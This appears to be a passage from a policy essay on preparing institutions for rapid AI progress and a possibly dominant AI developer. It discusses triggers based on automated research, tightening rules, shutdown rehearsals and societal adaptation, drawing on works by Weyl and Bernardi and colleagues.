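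MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one sign rapid progress has begun would be AI doing 50% of machine-learning researchers' work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. If AI did its half of the research instantly, the pace would double, so both thresholds could be reached at about the same time. A trigger meant to detect a single winner could also use the gap between developers, for instance when the second-best falls a year behind.

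A test based on a year's progress might detect an acceleration too late. If a developer's pace began doubling every four months, it would take about nine months before the previous twelve months contained two years' worth of progress at the old pace. By then the developer would be working more than four times as fast as before. Monthly reports from inspectors would give earlier warning, but with more false alarms.

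Measures also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computing power spent on pre-training, the main early stage of building a model, as an early regulatory measure that went wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the threshold. But a dominant developer could lobby for a looser measure. One solution would be to let a regulator tighten the rule on its own but require a legislative vote to loosen it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, lets its members tighten limits without ratifying a new treaty.

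Developers hold most of the evidence about automated research, so a trigger would need inspectors and whistleblowers already in place. A developer that refused to provide the figures could be legally presumed to have passed the threshold.

### Rehearsals

Governments can test an institution in a rehearsal before they have to depend on it. In 2016 Britain simulated a flu pandemic, in Exercise Cygnus, and found that its plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. Many weaknesses remained when Covid arrived, so someone must also be responsible for fixing the problems found in a rehearsal.

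An AI rehearsal could test several institutions at once. A judge could hear a mock emergency case at night, with technical evidence that only the developer fully understood. Inspectors could search for a training run that a cooperative developer had hidden. Engineers from another company could try to run a stored model without its developer's help. The results would be easy to measure, such as how many hours a shutdown took and which public services stopped working.

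Congress may have a group that could take part in a rehearsal. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious failures quickly and advise Congress on its response. A caucus cannot give companies orders, but taking part would show its members which powers were missing.

### Adapting without the developer's permission

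Weyl and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could do serious harm if the institutions using it were unprepared. They call the neglected half of the work "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, skills and laws so that society can use AI safely and share its benefits. They worry that governments and large organisations will become more capable while fewer people can check what they do. The effort of investigating people or building cases against them has limited how many a government could pursue at once, and AI could remove that limit. To restore the balance, Weyl and colleagues propose permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions and public legal models that citizens could use to challenge the state.

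Weyl and White's essay covers twelve areas, from identity checks to education, and does not rank them. By the rule of order, the checks on state power are more urgent than changes to schools or workplaces, because a society could still make those changes later. The essay also uses India's digital identity and payment systems to show how badly a rushed system can go wrong. They brought banking to hundreds of millions of people, but failed identity checks denied some of the poorest their food rations and pensions. Weyl and White work for Microsoft, which sells AI, so they have an interest in society learning to use it.

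Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation more exactly. They trace harm from the development of an AI capability, through its spread and use, to the first damage and its wider consequences. Most AI policy tries to control development or access. Adaptation reduces harm at the later stages without changing either, by making a dangerous use harder, blocking the damage or helping people recover. For an attack on a power grid, that could mean better detection of intruders, AI that finds and repairs weaknesses, and backup power for hospitals.

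Some researchers argue that adaptation will matter more as training becomes cheaper and more people can build powerful models. In 2020, the computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. A winner-take-all outcome would reverse this trend, because only one developer would have the most dangerous capabilities. If that developer kept its best model in-house, society would have no chance to adapt through experience, so inspectors would have to warn people what to prepare for.

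Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether those responses work. If each cycle took a year, it could fall behind a developer that changed its systems every few weeks.

Still, much of this work needs no agreement from any developer. A hospital can keep staff who know how to work without AI, and a city can use two suppliers for its emergency services. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from critical roles they already hold, such as running a company. That would work only if organisations kept training people who could take over those roles. A judge could then order a dominant system to shut down, and hospitals could keep running.
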